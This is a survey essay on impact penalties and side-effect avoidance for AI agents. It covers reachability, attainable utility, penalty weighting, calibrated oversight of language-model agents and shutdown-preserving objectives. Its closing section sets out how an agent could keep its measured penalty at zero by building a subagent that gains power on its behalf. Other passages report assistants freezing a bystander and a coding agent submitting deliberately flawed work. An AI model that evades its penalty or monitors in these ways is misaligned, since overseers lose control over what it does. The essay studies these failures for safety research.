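They compared the two in a simulated kitchen where one agent cooks after another. The first number in each cell below is how many more steps the first agent took than it would have if it had ignored everyone else. The second is how many more steps the second agent needed than it would have in an untouched kitchen.

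| Situation | No auxiliary reward | First agent's own future tasks | Successor's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food spoils if the fridge stays open | 0, impossible | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Successor has a peanut allergy | 0, impossible | 1, impossible | 2, 0 |
| Successor is too short for the top shelf | 0, impossible | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Successor needs a hot oven | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

Considering its own future tasks was enough for the first agent to close the fridge, because it would need fresh food too. This wasn't enough in the allergy case, because an agent without an allergy needs only a clean kitchen. It wiped the surfaces and left them unsafe for a successor who needed them disinfected. It also put the salt on a shelf that it could reach easily but its shorter successor couldn't. Auxiliary goals based on the agent's own abilities fail when other people's abilities differ.

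In the oven case, the agent helped its successor by switching on an oven the agent didn't need, which saved the successor two steps. A designer who wants only to prevent harm can replace V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent then loses reward for making someone worse off but gains none for making them better off.

Another test shows that an agent's behaviour can depend heavily on how the designer combines several people's goals. Six agents enter a room by different doors, and each wants to play with the same doll. If the first agent maximises the average value, it leaves the doll near the majority. If it maximises the value for whoever is worst off, it moves the doll towards the most distant door. If it gets credit only for not making anyone worse off, it puts the doll back where it was, because moving it would hurt at least one of them. An agent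 that considers only its own future tasks leaves the doll by its own door.

Too much concern for others can also lead to interference. In one example, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses the second agent's garden. The second agent loses 20 reward whenever somebody walks through. With a caring coefficient of 1 for the second agent, the first agent walks around the garden, but with a coefficient of 10 it gives up 50 reward to build a fence, which forces the third agent to take the long way round too. In a workshop environment, raising the coefficient eventually made the first agent carry so much material for its successor that the two agents' average reward fell.

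Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues assume that the designer knows the distribution of other agents' value functions, and they warn that an agent given the wrong distribution could cause more harm while trying to help. They also assume that the other agents follow fixed policies and act only after the first agent has finished, whereas people who share a kitchen use it at the same time and change their plans.

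### People missing from the set

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied how an agent that helps one person affects a bystander its objective leaves out. They trained assistants to help a user in 5 × 5 gridworlds by moving boxes, while a bystander pursued its own goals. They counted the bystander as disempowered if, over the episode, its actions had less influence on the state three steps later than they did with an assistant that acted at random. Each figure below is the share of 100 randomly generated layouts in which the bystander was disempowered.

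| What the assistant can do | Trained to increase the user's influence | Trained to infer and serve the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Assistants that served the user's goal and could freeze the bystander did so whenever it tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise that got in the user's way.

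These agents had no impact penalty, so the figures don't measure how AUP would have done. But a penalty based on the assistant's own goals probably wouldn't have prevented the freezing, because each freeze wears off after three steps and hardly changes what the assistant can do later. Yang and colleagues make a related point about measures of which states are reachable. If a door opens only when the assistant chooses to open it, the bystander no longer controls whether it gets in, but the door still leads to the same rooms, so such a measure may not change.

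The percentages depend on using a random assistant as the baseline. In one layout, a box traps the bystander in a corner from the start, and the trained assistant leaves the box there. A random assistant would sometimes move the box, so leaving it counts as disempowerment. It would not count if the baseline were an idle assistant, which would also leave the box in place.

Adding the bystander's influence to the assistant's objective increased that influence in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original assistant disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned less reward as a result. Yang and colleagues gave both people equal weight and acknowledge that there is no correct answer about whom to favour. With several bystanders, the designer would also need to know what each can do.

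### Naming what must not be lost

Other recent proposals choose specific auxiliary goals. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) includes a goal that is worth 1 if the agent's off switch works and 0 if it doesn't. Because the agent can't see the true state, the penalty uses the agent's beliefs to calculate each goal's expected value before and after an action, then averages the absolute changes.

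An average over auxiliary goals can hide a change in the most important one. If a list contains 20 goals and disabling the shutdown switch affects only one of them, the average changes by at most 0.05. Nayebi therefore adds a separate penalty for the switch and gives it more weight than the average over the other goals. In a one-round game, every optimal policy then leaves the predicted chance of a successful shutdown unchanged. The proof holds for any choice of other goals, but it requires a correct test of whether the switch works.

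*From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) proposes preserving a supervisor's ability to intervene in a group of agents, rather than one agent's ability to earn auxiliary rewards. The proposal is still a research agenda, which calls for small models in which researchers can list every intervention and check whether the group's growth removes one or all of them. Overman and Bayati, who allow any scoring function in place of an auxiliary goal, also leave the designer to find functions that cover what matters.

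*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) replaces the list of goals with a grade of 0, 4/5 or 1 for the harm of each action. A gate works out the lowest level of harm that the agent can guarantee never to exceed, and allows only actions that keep this guarantee possible. As long as the agent obeys the gate, the guaranteed level never gets worse, whatever the agent's reward function is. A learned gate works equally well if its errors stay below 1/10, which is half the distance between the two closest grades. In effect, avoiding harm is the only auxiliary goal, and no task reward can override it. The guarantee covers only the family of worlds that the paper defines, and the gate can't protect anything that the grades leave out.

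## How the description of states changes the penalty

Reachability and attainable utility both depend on a list of possible states. In a gridworld, the program already contains that list. Anywhere else, someone has to decide what a state records. The same accident can receive very different penalties under two accurate descriptions of the same room.

### A lamp and a vase

Relative reachability averages lost reachability over all states, so an object can count for more if more of its conditions are recorded as separate states. In an invented example that extends the two-vase room of Krakovna and colleagues, a room contains a lamp and a vase. The vase is either whole or broken. The lamp is either broken or working at one of c brightness settings, and the robot can switch between the settings. The room therefore has 2(c + 1) states, and with undiscounted reachability, a robot that has done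 nothing so far could reach all of them.

If the robot breaks the lamp, it can reach only the two states with a broken lamp. It has lost 2c of the 2(c + 1) states, so the deviation is c/(c + 1). If it breaks the vase instead, it loses half of the states, whatever c is.

| Lamp settings in the description (c) | States | Deviation from breaking the lamp | Deviation from breaking the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
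| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 20 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The lamp is the same in every row. When it is described with nine settings, it counts almost twice as much as the vase in the penalty, so a robot that can't avoid knocking one of them over will knock over the vase, even if the vase is an heirloom and the lamp is cheap.

This result holds only if the robot can switch the lamp between its forms. If the forms are instead nine possible colours and the robot can't repaint the lamp, it can reach only four of the 20 states at the start. Breaking either object removes two of those four, for a deviation of 0.1. The objects count equally again, but a penalty weight that protected them when the deviation was 0.5 may be too low when it is 0.1.

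Including irreversible details in the state description can also make the penalty depend on timing. Suppose a state records only the vase and a clock that counts from 1 to 100. Breaking the vase when the clock reads 10 makes 91 of the 200 states unreachable, for a deviation of 0.455. Breaking it when the clock reads 90 makes only 11 states unreachable, for a deviation of 0.055.

### Billions of coarse features

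Armstrong and Levinstein propose describing the world by a very long list of broad features, an approach they call "twenty billion questions". Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotation of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds belong to the same cell if all their feature values match after rounding. As in the rain example, the penalty R is the largest change that switching on the AI makes to any cell's probability.

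The comparison only works with a coarse description of the world, because an exact description includes whether the AI is running, so every exact world has probability zero either with the AI on or with it off. A coarse description also leaves out differences that nobody cares about, such as a slight shift in the position of a president's atoms. Lindner and colleagues add that too much detail can lead an agent to base its decisions on irrelevant things. For example, an agent that forecasts online sales doesn't need a separate model of every customer.

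The features on the list, such as Io's rotation, don't have to matter to anyone. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that if the list is long and varied enough, an AI can't gain great power without disturbing something on it. The AI estimates R itself, so nobody has to measure the features. Their definitions can also be rough. For example, the designer could define the closing share price as the signal on a particular wire. In a world without a stock exchange, that wire would carry noise, but it would do so whether or not the AI was on. However, the designer has to leave out anything too closely tied to the AI being on, such as its own electricity consumption. The whole county's consumption would be acceptable if the AI's share were too small to distinguish from noise.

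This measure becomes less sensitive to a change in any one feature as the list grows. Suppose the AI fixes the value of a feature that would otherwise be a coin flip. If this is the only feature, R is 0.5. If the list also contains nine independent coin flips, there are 1,024 equally likely cells, and the AI doubles the probability of half of them and reduces the rest to zero. No cell's probability changes by more than 1/1,024, so R falls to about 0.001. With billions of such features, R stays close to zero unless the AI makes almost the whole list predictable.

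Armstrong and Levinstein say that "softer" versions of the maximum might also work. Total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any event, gives 0.5 in both cases. But many trivial changes can add up to a large distance. If the AI moves the probability of each of a billion independent coin flips from 0.5 to 0.501, the distance is almost 1.

A designer could compare the features one at a time. Naiff and Goel's version does this by taking the largest difference between any feature's actual and baseline values, but the result then depends on the units. If air pressure is in pascals, a change of 2,000, or about 2%, outweighs a 1,500-point crash that halves a share index. In hectopascals, the same pressure change is only 20, so the crash outweighs it.

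### The orbit objection

Choosing better units doesn't settle which changes matter. In Naiff and Goel's example of the unbalanced Earth, an AI that measured impact by mass displaced would accept killing everyone if that helped restore the planets' orbits. All living people together weigh roughly 400 billion kilograms, less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass.

Describing states with a long, varied list of variables works better than using mass alone, because killing everyone would also disturb share prices, electricity use and city lights. But if the list also includes orbits, the designer still has to give city lights more weight.

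Naiff and Goel conclude that the features have to come from what people value, though they allow for proxies. People would call the disappearance of the Moon a large impact even if they didn't care about the Moon itself, because it would change so many things they do care about.

### Weights and learned features

Weighting the states easily corrects the lamp example, and Krakovna told AXRP that these weights are one place where human preferences could go. If each of the nine working settings gets a ninth of the weight, the deviation from breaking the lamp is 0.5 again. But someone first has to notice that the nine settings are versions of the same thing. A house with 30 objects, each whole or broken, has over a billion states, so nobody could set the weights one by one. A program that learned the weights from human feedback would have to guess almost all of them.

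The similarity-based version of reachability doesn't solve this problem. It gives the robot partial credit for reaching a brightness close to the target, but a broken lamp isn't close to any working setting, so all nine settings still become unreachable together.

The penalty could also use whatever description of states the agent learns for itself. A commenter on Turner's post *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019) argues that a useful agent won't give any weight to the air it displaces, but will represent humans in detail if they matter to its plans. Designers would then get a sensible description without having to write one. However, an agent's plans may not involve the things its owner cares about. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) gives the example of an agent that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it, because its model doesn't include that effect. The encoder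 in the SafeLife experiments did learn a useful auxiliary goal from images, but nobody knew what the single number it output represented.

Naiff and Goel suggest learning a measure of impact from human ratings, which they argue should be easier than learning people's values. Overestimating an impact only makes the agent more cautious than necessary. People also agree more about what is important than about what is good. For example, both supporters and opponents of an invasion would call it a major event. When ratings differ, the designer can use the highest one.

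That last rule becomes restrictive as the number of raters grows, because almost any action will seem important to at least one of them. A robot that moved a garden chair might incur the same penalty as one that demolished the shed, if one rater cared strongly about where the chair was.

### Asking people which features may change

In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) describe each state by its features, which are free, locked or unknown. The agent may change free features but not locked ones. It can ask its user for permission to change unknown features, and it treats them as locked until the user agrees. This makes the method a constraint instead of a penalty.

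In the paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch on the other side of a building. The quickest route would dirty a clean carpet. Other routes go through a closed door, and some of these also require moving a box. The robot first plans as if it could change every unknown feature, and notes which ones the plan changes. It then plans again without changing different combinations of these features, until the plans change no new ones. One box and one door don't appear in any of the plans, so the robot never needs to ask about them.

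If the agent can ask only one question, about at most k features, it chooses by minimax regret. It picks the question that minimizes how much worse off it could be than if it had asked the best alternative. For example, suppose the carpet route is worth 10, the door route 8 and a slow route that changes nothing 3, and the agent can ask about one feature. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that only the door was allowed, and it gets 3 instead of 8, a regret of 5. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that only the carpet was allowed, and it gets 3 instead of 10, a regret of 7, so it should ask about the carpet.

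Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 small grids, each with ten randomly placed carpets. Its questions were as good as those from an exhaustive search, and it found them much faster when questions covered several features. Its advantage over a simpler method that picks features greedily was largest when the agent could ask about four features and all ten were relevant. When the agent could ask about nearly everything, even random questions did well.

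The main difficulty is computation. In the worst case, the number of plans doubles with each relevant feature. Conditional permissions, such as letting the robot open a door provided it closes it again, add to the number of possible questions. Approximations can make the questions worse, but they don't make the agent less safe, because it still changes nothing without permission. For an agent that starts without any safe plan, Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), try to find one, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible.

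Asking the user doesn't remove the need for a good description, because they can't lock a feature that isn't on the list. The method also assumes that the agent has a complete model of its world. It compares features with their initial values, which can bring back interference. If somebody is about to open a door that the agent has to leave closed, every plan that lets them open it violates the constraint. The test grids had nobody else in them, so this couldn't happen there.

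Lindner and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by having the agent ask for feedback when the impact penalty is high. This would save the user from questions about trivial changes, as long as the penalty was high for the important ones.

### Whether attainable utility avoids the problem

Turner argues that comparing states is the wrong way to think about impact. Losing your keys, being locked in a room or losing your sight may involve only a small physical change, but each greatly affects your ability to get what you want. On this view, a designer doesn't need a measure of distance between states. Turner concedes in a note to the post that the description must still be able to represent what you care about, so a description that treats everything as a single state would fail.

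This is a good argument against measuring impact by mass or by the number of changed features. It doesn't make attainable utility independent of the description, though, because the auxiliary goals have to be defined over some description of the states. If the designer gives every state a random reward, as Turner and colleagues did in their gridworlds, the goals depend on how many states the description contains.

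In the lamp and vase example, suppose each state has an independent random reward between 0 and 1, the robot can stay in any state it reaches, and γ is close to 1. The average attainable utility per step is then about n/(n + 1), where n is the number of states the robot can reach. Shutting the robot down leaves it in a single state, with an average reward of 0.5. The table shows the average loss of attainable utility per step.

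| Lamp settings | Break the lamp | Break the vase | Shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| 9 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| 99 | 0.33 | 0.005 | 0.50 |

With nine settings, breaking the lamp counts more than six times as much as breaking the vase, compared with less than twice as much under relative reachability. As the description gets longer, the penalty for breaking the vase almost disappears, because half of a very long list of random rewards still contains one nearly as good as the best.

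The loss from shutdown stays large in every description, which partly supports Turner's view. In the comments, he describes AUP as an attempt to penalize catastrophic disempowerment. Random goals may be good enough for that, since a drastic change in an agent's options affects almost any goal, but they are much less reliable for protecting a vase.

The designer can avoid the distortion by deciding that brightness doesn't matter and choosing goals that ignore it. A goal that gives a reward of 1 for any working lamp has the same attainable utility whether the state description records one brightness setting or nine. Relative reachability could also ignore brightness if it measured whether the robot can reach some state with a working lamp, instead of counting each setting.

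A commenter on Turner's post worries that the agent would need detailed knowledge of human values to judge impact in this way. Another replies that small errors in the auxiliary goals should do less harm than small errors in a reward the agent maximises. This seems right, because the agent has no reason to push an auxiliary goal to an extreme. But the reply is reassuring only if the goals are roughly right, and random rewards over a badly chosen list of states may not be.

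### What the agent can't see

The formulas also assume that the agent knows which state it is in. A real robot has to infer the state from observations such as camera images. Naiff and Goel recommend studying impact penalties in partially observable Markov decision processes, in which the agent's observations depend on the state but may not reveal it completely.

Comparing observations directly would be a poor way to measure impact. When a robot turns its camera towards the window, nearly every pixel changes even though nothing in the room does, and when it knocks over a vase behind it, the image may stay the same. An auxiliary goal learned from camera images has the same limitation, because it can reflect only what appears in them.

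The penalty therefore has to use the agent's beliefs about the state. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 2 for throwing out a closed box and believes there is a 10% chance that the box contains a vase. Let λ = 10, and let losing the vase be a deviation of 1.

| | Penalty only for damage it observes | Penalty for expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| Throw out the box unopened | 2 | 1 |
| Look inside, and keep the box if it holds a vase | 1.8 | 1.8 |

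The robot does better by not looking inside if the penalty covers only observed damage, but if the penalty covers expected damage, the robot looks inside as long as doing so lowers its reward by less than 0.8.

This depends on the robot's estimate being reasonable. If its model gives the vase a probability of 1% instead of 10%, looking inside is worth only 0.08 more than throwing out the box unopened, so if looking lowers its reward by 0.1, the robot no longer does it. If the model doesn't include vases, no choice of penalty weight will protect them.

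### When the world model changes

An agent's model of the world usually improves as it learns, and this can change the penalty even if the formula stays the same. Suppose the robot with random auxiliary goals first describes the lamp as either working or broken. Breaking the vase then reduces average attainable utility by 0.13. If walking around the vase reduces the robot's reward by 0.1 in the same units and λ = 1, the robot takes the detour. Later it learns that the lamp has nine brightness settings, but learns nothing new about the vase. If the designer draws new random goals over the longer list of states, the penalty for breaking the vase falls to 0.04, and the robot breaks it.

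Lindner and colleagues point out that an advanced AI may benefit from changing its features to make better predictions. The designer would then no longer control how coarse those features are. Armstrong and Levinstein similarly warn that if the designer defines R carelessly, a change in how the AI processes its inputs could change what R measures.

A new model may also lack a clear counterpart for an old concept, which Naiff and Goel call model splintering. They give the example of a person who loses their religious faith and stops regarding private blasphemy as a serious act. A commenter on Turner's post gives a legal example. Land ownership once extended upwards indefinitely, and people had to revise the concept only when aeroplanes appeared. A penalty for trespass based on the old definition would have applied to every flight over private land.

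Another commenter objects that vases and cats don't become meaningless when an agent's model changes, because the agent can translate its old concepts into new ones. This works for the lamp, where all nine new states correspond to the old state "working". It is less clear that it works for land ownership, because the old definition was consistent with both allowing and forbidding flights. People had to choose based on what they wanted ownership to achieve.

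Some concepts may turn out not to refer to anything real. A third commenter asks how an AI should protect a person's ability to make ghosts happy. The AI can't preserve the ghosts' actual happiness, because ghosts don't exist, and if it preserves the happiness the person expects to achieve, it has a reason to maintain their false belief.

A designer could prevent some of these changes by freezing the description that the penalty uses. Naiff and Goel suggest teaching the agent about impact late in training, once it has a good world model, and without changing that model, for instance by training a separate impact classifier. The penalty would then keep its meaning as long as the model stayed the same. But an agent that continued to learn after deployment would have to either translate its new model into the frozen description or keep judging impact with the old model. In the second case, it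 could learn that a chemical was poisonous and still incur no penalty for releasing it, because the frozen description didn't distinguish that chemical from water.

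## How heavily to weigh the penalty

After choosing the baseline, the deviation measure and the auxiliary goals, a designer still has to set the penalty weight λ, which converts impact into task reward. In Lindner and colleagues' chemical plant example, reward depends on output and the deviation is the mass of waste, so λ sets how much output offsets one tonne of waste. If the designer measures waste in kilograms instead of tonnes, every deviation becomes a thousand times larger, and λ must be a thousand times smaller to keep the plant's behaviour the same.

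### The Scale term in AUP

Attainable utility is already measured in reward, but the size of the auxiliary rewards is arbitrary. Turner and colleagues prove that doubling every auxiliary reward doubles the AUP penalty. They also prove that doubling the task reward leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged only if the designer doubles λ as well. To remove the first dependence, they divide the penalty by

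Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅), summed over all auxiliary goals i

This is the total attainable utility if the agent does nothing. In the earlier example of a robot with a vase in front of it and γ = 0.9, the total over the three auxiliary goals is 2.11. Stepping through the vase has a penalty of 0.875, or 41% of the total, and stepping around it has a penalty of 0.146, or 7%. Doubling the auxiliary rewards doesn't change either percentage.

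Adding a constant to the auxiliary rewards changes the scaled penalties. Suppose the designer adds 1 to every auxiliary reward at every step, and the episode never ends. The best way to pursue each goal stays the same, but every Q-value rises by 1/(1 − γ) = 10. The unscaled penalties don't change, but Scale rises from 2.1 to 32.1, so breaking the vase now counts as only 2.7%. Turner and colleagues also allow the designer to divide by the penalty for some mild action instead. This solves the problem because each penalty is a difference between Q-values, so the constant cancels. If the mild action is stepping around the vase, then breaking the vase counts as six mild actions, and λ is the task reward needed to justify one mild action.

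### Why an AUP agent with λ above 1 never finishes

In most of Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, which also ends the episode. After that it can't collect any auxiliary reward, so every auxiliary Q-value for the final move is 0. With the first version of Scale, the penalty for that move is

Σ | 0 − Qᵢ(s, ∅) | = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅) = Scale(s)

and the reward for finishing is

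1 − λ · Scale(s) / Scale(s) = 1 − λ

If λ is above 1, finishing has a negative reward and doing nothing has a reward of 0, so the agent never finishes. This holds for any layout and any set of positive auxiliary rewards, including random ones. If the task reward is r instead of 1, the threshold is λ = r.

The agent may stop working at a lower λ because moving also incurs penalties. At the default λ of 0.67, finishing is worth 0.33. If each step had the same 7% penalty as stepping around the vase, nine steps would reduce the total by 0.42, and the agent would do better to stay where it was. With γ = 0.996, the same nine steps would reduce the total by only about 0.016.

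The threshold probably also explains why Model-free AUP left the off switch alone only when λ was above 1. Reaching the goal required disabling the switch, and with λ above 1 the goal was no longer worth the penalty.

### Starting high and lowering the weight

Turner and colleagues loosely interpret λ as the designer's belief about how badly the task reward may be misspecified. This suggests a larger λ for a less trustworthy reward, but it doesn't give a number. In practice, they suggest lowering λ until the agent does its task, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough.

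Armstrong and Levinstein had already considered this procedure and found it "not especially safe", because nobody knows how fast to lower the weight. The designer might spend a million steps in the range where the AI does nothing, then pass over the safe range in a single step.

An example with invented numbers shows what determines the width of that range. An agent can do nothing, follow a careful plan with a reward of 5 and a deviation of 1, or follow a drastic plan.

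| Drastic plan's reward | Drastic plan's deviation | Values of λ at which the careful plan is best |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 4.0 to 5 |
| 100 | 15 | none |
| 6 | 15 | 0.07 to 5 |

In the first row, a designer who starts at λ = 12 and keeps halving it goes from 6, where the agent does nothing, to 3, where it follows the drastic plan. With smaller steps, the designer would find the careful plan. Smaller steps wouldn't help in the second row, because the agent switches directly from doing nothing to the drastic plan at a λ of about 6.7. Lindner and colleagues point out that other common tuning procedures can skip the safe range too.

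The third row shows the effect of limiting the task reward. Armstrong and Levinstein recommend a bounded reward whose maximum the AI can nearly reach fairly easily, so that it has little to gain from more drastic plans. Of the precautions discussed here, this seems the easiest to apply, at least for tasks where people can say how much is enough.

Armstrong and Levinstein mainly object that a safe range may not exist. If people learn that the AI has done anything, the news might affect economic policy or the future development of AI. If the measure counts all these consequences, every useful action could be high-impact. Instead of lowering the weight, they suggest exempting the intended effect from the penalty. For an AI that sends a message O, the measure would compare the world with the AI on and off, given that O is sent in both cases. A random message generator makes it possible for O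 to be sent when the AI is off. The penalty would then cover everything except the message's content, which could still be dangerous.

Naiff and Goel add that designers may not notice when they have left the safe range of penalty weights. The agent may foresee long-term effects that its designers don't, so the weight may already be too low even if the agent looks useful and harmless during tuning.

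### The weight as the price of a constraint

A designer could also limit the total deviation and have the agent maximise its reward within that limit. Lindner and colleagues explain that λ is then the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint, the weight at which the penalised problem has the same solution as the constrained one. λ is also the extra reward the agent could earn if the designer allowed one more unit of deviation. TurnTrout (2020), in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, similarly describes the parameter as an exchange rate between impact and utility in the penalised version and as a search radius in the constrained one.

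A limit on impact can work even when no penalty weight does. With a limit of 1, the agent in the example follows the careful plan in all three rows, including the second.

However, the limit has to apply to every outcome. If it applies only to the average deviation, the agent in the second row can get a higher average reward by choosing its plan at random. It can follow the drastic plan with a probability of 1/15 and otherwise do nothing. This gives an average deviation of 1 and an average reward of 6.7, compared with 5 for the careful plan.

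### Adjusting the weight while the agent works

Overman and Bayati limit how often the agent does harm and let a program adjust λ to meet that limit. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, adapts AUP to language-model agents, which usually have no auxiliary Q-values to compare. At each step:

1. The agent proposes several actions and gives each a usefulness score U. The list always includes a baseline action, such as deferring to a person.
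2. Several overseers also score each action, and the penalty Δ is the sum of the absolute differences from their scores for the baseline action.
3. The program carries out the action with the highest U − λΔ, and chooses the baseline action in a tie.
4. The program observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, which measures the harm done, and updates the weight:

λ ← λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here α is the harm rate the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments to λ. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.1, a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.01, so λ stays level if one step in ten does harm. The method doesn't need a Scale term, because λ adapts to the size of the penalty.

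The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. If λ starts at λ₀ and reaches λ_T after T steps, then

average loss = α + (λ_T − λ₀) / (ηT)

The average can therefore stay well above α only if λ keeps growing. But above some threshold λ̄, the agent always chooses the baseline action. If that action is harmless, the loss is 0 and λ falls again. As long as λ starts no higher than λ̄ + η, it never exceeds that value, so

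average loss ≤ α + [ (λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1 ] / T

This holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an opponent chooses. With λ̄ = 1, λ₀ = 0 and η = 0.1, the extra term is 0.11 after 100 steps and 0.011 after 1,000.

Much of the harm can come early. Overman and Bayati construct a simple case in which the agent has one harmful action and one baseline action. With λ̄ = 1 and the settings above, the agent does harm on each of the first 12 steps before λ is high enough to stop it. Starting with λ at the threshold, much like the older advice to start high, prevents this, but the agent then does nothing useful until λ falls.

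### What the guarantee assumes

The proof requires a baseline action that is harmless in every situation. If the baseline action for an agent driving a car were letting go of the steering wheel, each crash would raise λ and make the agent more likely to let go again.

For every other action, at least one overseer must also give a score different from the baseline's. If no harmful action is worth more than B above the baseline, and each has a penalty of at least κ, then a weight of λ = B/κ is enough to prevent them all. If the overseers give harmful actions almost the same scores as the baseline, κ is small and λ may have to be so high that it also prevents useful actions.

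The program also has to learn the true loss after each step. Overman and Bayati show that a delay of up to D steps adds at most D/T to the bound, and that random errors matter less over time if they average out. Systematic errors persist. If a judge overlooks a third of violations, for example, a measured rate of 10% means a true rate of 15%.

### Results with language models

Overman and Bayati tested the method on two text adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that tracks unethical choices such as deception and theft. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the actions, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The baseline was the available action with the fewest violations, and the loss was the number of violations beyond that minimum. Each figure is an average over ten runs of 100 steps.

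| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty (λ = 0) | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The rates were close to their targets, and the agent remained useful. With the 15% target, it lost no reward in the first game and about a fifth in the second. With the 10% target, the highest λ averaged 0.57 in the first game and 0.76 in the second, which suggests that a fixed weight tuned on one game might not suit the other.

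The results depend on Sonnet's judgement, however, because separate calls to the same model counted the violations and so determined both the baseline and the loss. The loss can also exceed 1 when an action involves several violations, although the theorem assumes it can't.

In a software test, weaker reviewers kept a stronger coding agent's rate of deliberately flawed work close to the chosen targets. With a target of 10%, the rate ranged from 9.8% to 11.1% across four ways of choosing the baseline action, including a fixed fallback and the action with the highest average overseer score. Similar rates are expected, since the update rule adjusts λ to each baseline. The comparison doesn't include how much of the work succeeded, so it doesn't show whether the four baselines were equally useful.

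A gridworld test compared the method with AUP at a fixed λ of 0.2. The agents had to cross a grid without harming animals, whose numbers rose in summer and fell in winter. In winter, the fixed-weight agent was too cautious and visited 19 cells in 70 steps, while the adaptive agent visited 36. When both agents did harm on about 22.5% of steps, the adaptive agent earned a total reward of 70 and the fixed-weight agent earned 62. The advantage is modest, and the researchers designed the changing seasons to make a fixed weight perform badly.

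Overman and Bayati acknowledge that controlling a long-run rate is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes, which need separate monitoring of individual actions. The program raises λ only after harm has occurred. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a thousand harmless steps would lower λ by 5 unless the designer set a minimum, so the agent takes more risks after a long safe period. A positive target also means tolerating some harm, which is reasonable for rude remarks in a game but not for the loss of a power station.

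### Ranking objectives instead of weighing them

With any finite penalty weight λ, a large enough task reward can outweigh a given impact. A strict ranking prevents this by comparing actions on the most important objective first and using each lower objective only to break ties. Nayebi ranks five objectives in this order: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing the task.

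Nayebi implements the ranking as a weighted sum with large gaps between the weights. Let the task's utility lie between −B and B, and let c be the smallest impact penalty above zero. The most that a change in the task's utility can add is 2B times the task's weight, so impact always takes priority if

weight of low impact > (2B / c) · weight of the task

With B = 10 and c = 0.05, low impact must be weighted more than 400 times as heavily as the task. Similar conditions apply to truthfulness and deference. If the penalty can be arbitrarily small, no finite weight is enough.

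A strict ranking works well for a condition that is either met or not, such as whether the off switch works, but less well for impact, because almost every useful action has some. Even walking past a vase slightly changes what a robot can attain, so a robot that ranked low impact above its task would stand still. Nayebi's proof for a one-round game avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can always wait for approval and send a truthful message with no impact.

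The weighted sum is also harder to use over many steps, because an agent might accept a violation now in return for gains later. Nayebi's proof rules this out only if the loss from one violation exceeds the most the agent could gain over all later steps. Larger weights raise both amounts, so they help only when the agent heavily discounts the future. For the low-impact objective, the discount factor γ has to be below c/(2 + c), which is at most 1/3 and about 0.024 in the example. Turner and colleagues used 0.996. Nayebi suggests clipping rewards when γ is higher, but clipping only the task reward wouldn't be enough, because the agent could also gain later from the higher-ranked objectives, which have much larger weights.

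## Keeping the penalty low without keeping the impact low

If a plan's measured deviation is zero, its penalty is zero at any weight. A capable agent could therefore look for plans that change a great deal without changing what the penalty measures. Stuart Armstrong, who had proposed the coarse-feature measure with Levinstein, described such a plan in a series of LessWrong posts in 2020. The agent builds a second agent, called a subagent, to do the work.

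### The robot that avoids the teleporters

In Armstrong's first example, a robot in a long corridor earns a reward when it stands on a blue button at the far end. Alcoves along the corridor contain teleporters, and a robot that steps into one can teleport anywhere from then on, which makes it very powerful in this small world. To prevent the robot from gaining this power, the designer uses one auxiliary goal, a large reward for standing on a red button that only a teleporting robot can reach.

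The robot starts two moves from a teleporter. Moving closer would raise the attainable utility of the red-button goal, and moving away would lower it. If the reward for reaching the blue button is large enough, the robot zigzags down the corridor to the button, always staying two moves from the nearest teleporter. So far, the penalty has kept the robot from gaining the power to teleport.

Now suppose that parts for a second robot lie within the first robot's reach. The first robot can assemble them without moving closer to a teleporter, so its own quickest route to the red button stays the same and it incurs no penalty. Once the second robot is running, the first does nothing forever, which also incurs no penalty under the stepwise baseline. The second robot walks into a teleporter and appears on the blue button. This saves time whenever walking to the blue button would take at least three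 turns longer than the assembly.

### How the first agent's prospects stay the same

A powerful second robot would normally affect what the first robot can do. It might carry the first robot to the red button or stand in its way, and either would change the first robot's attainable utility. The first robot can avoid that change by programming the second one carefully.

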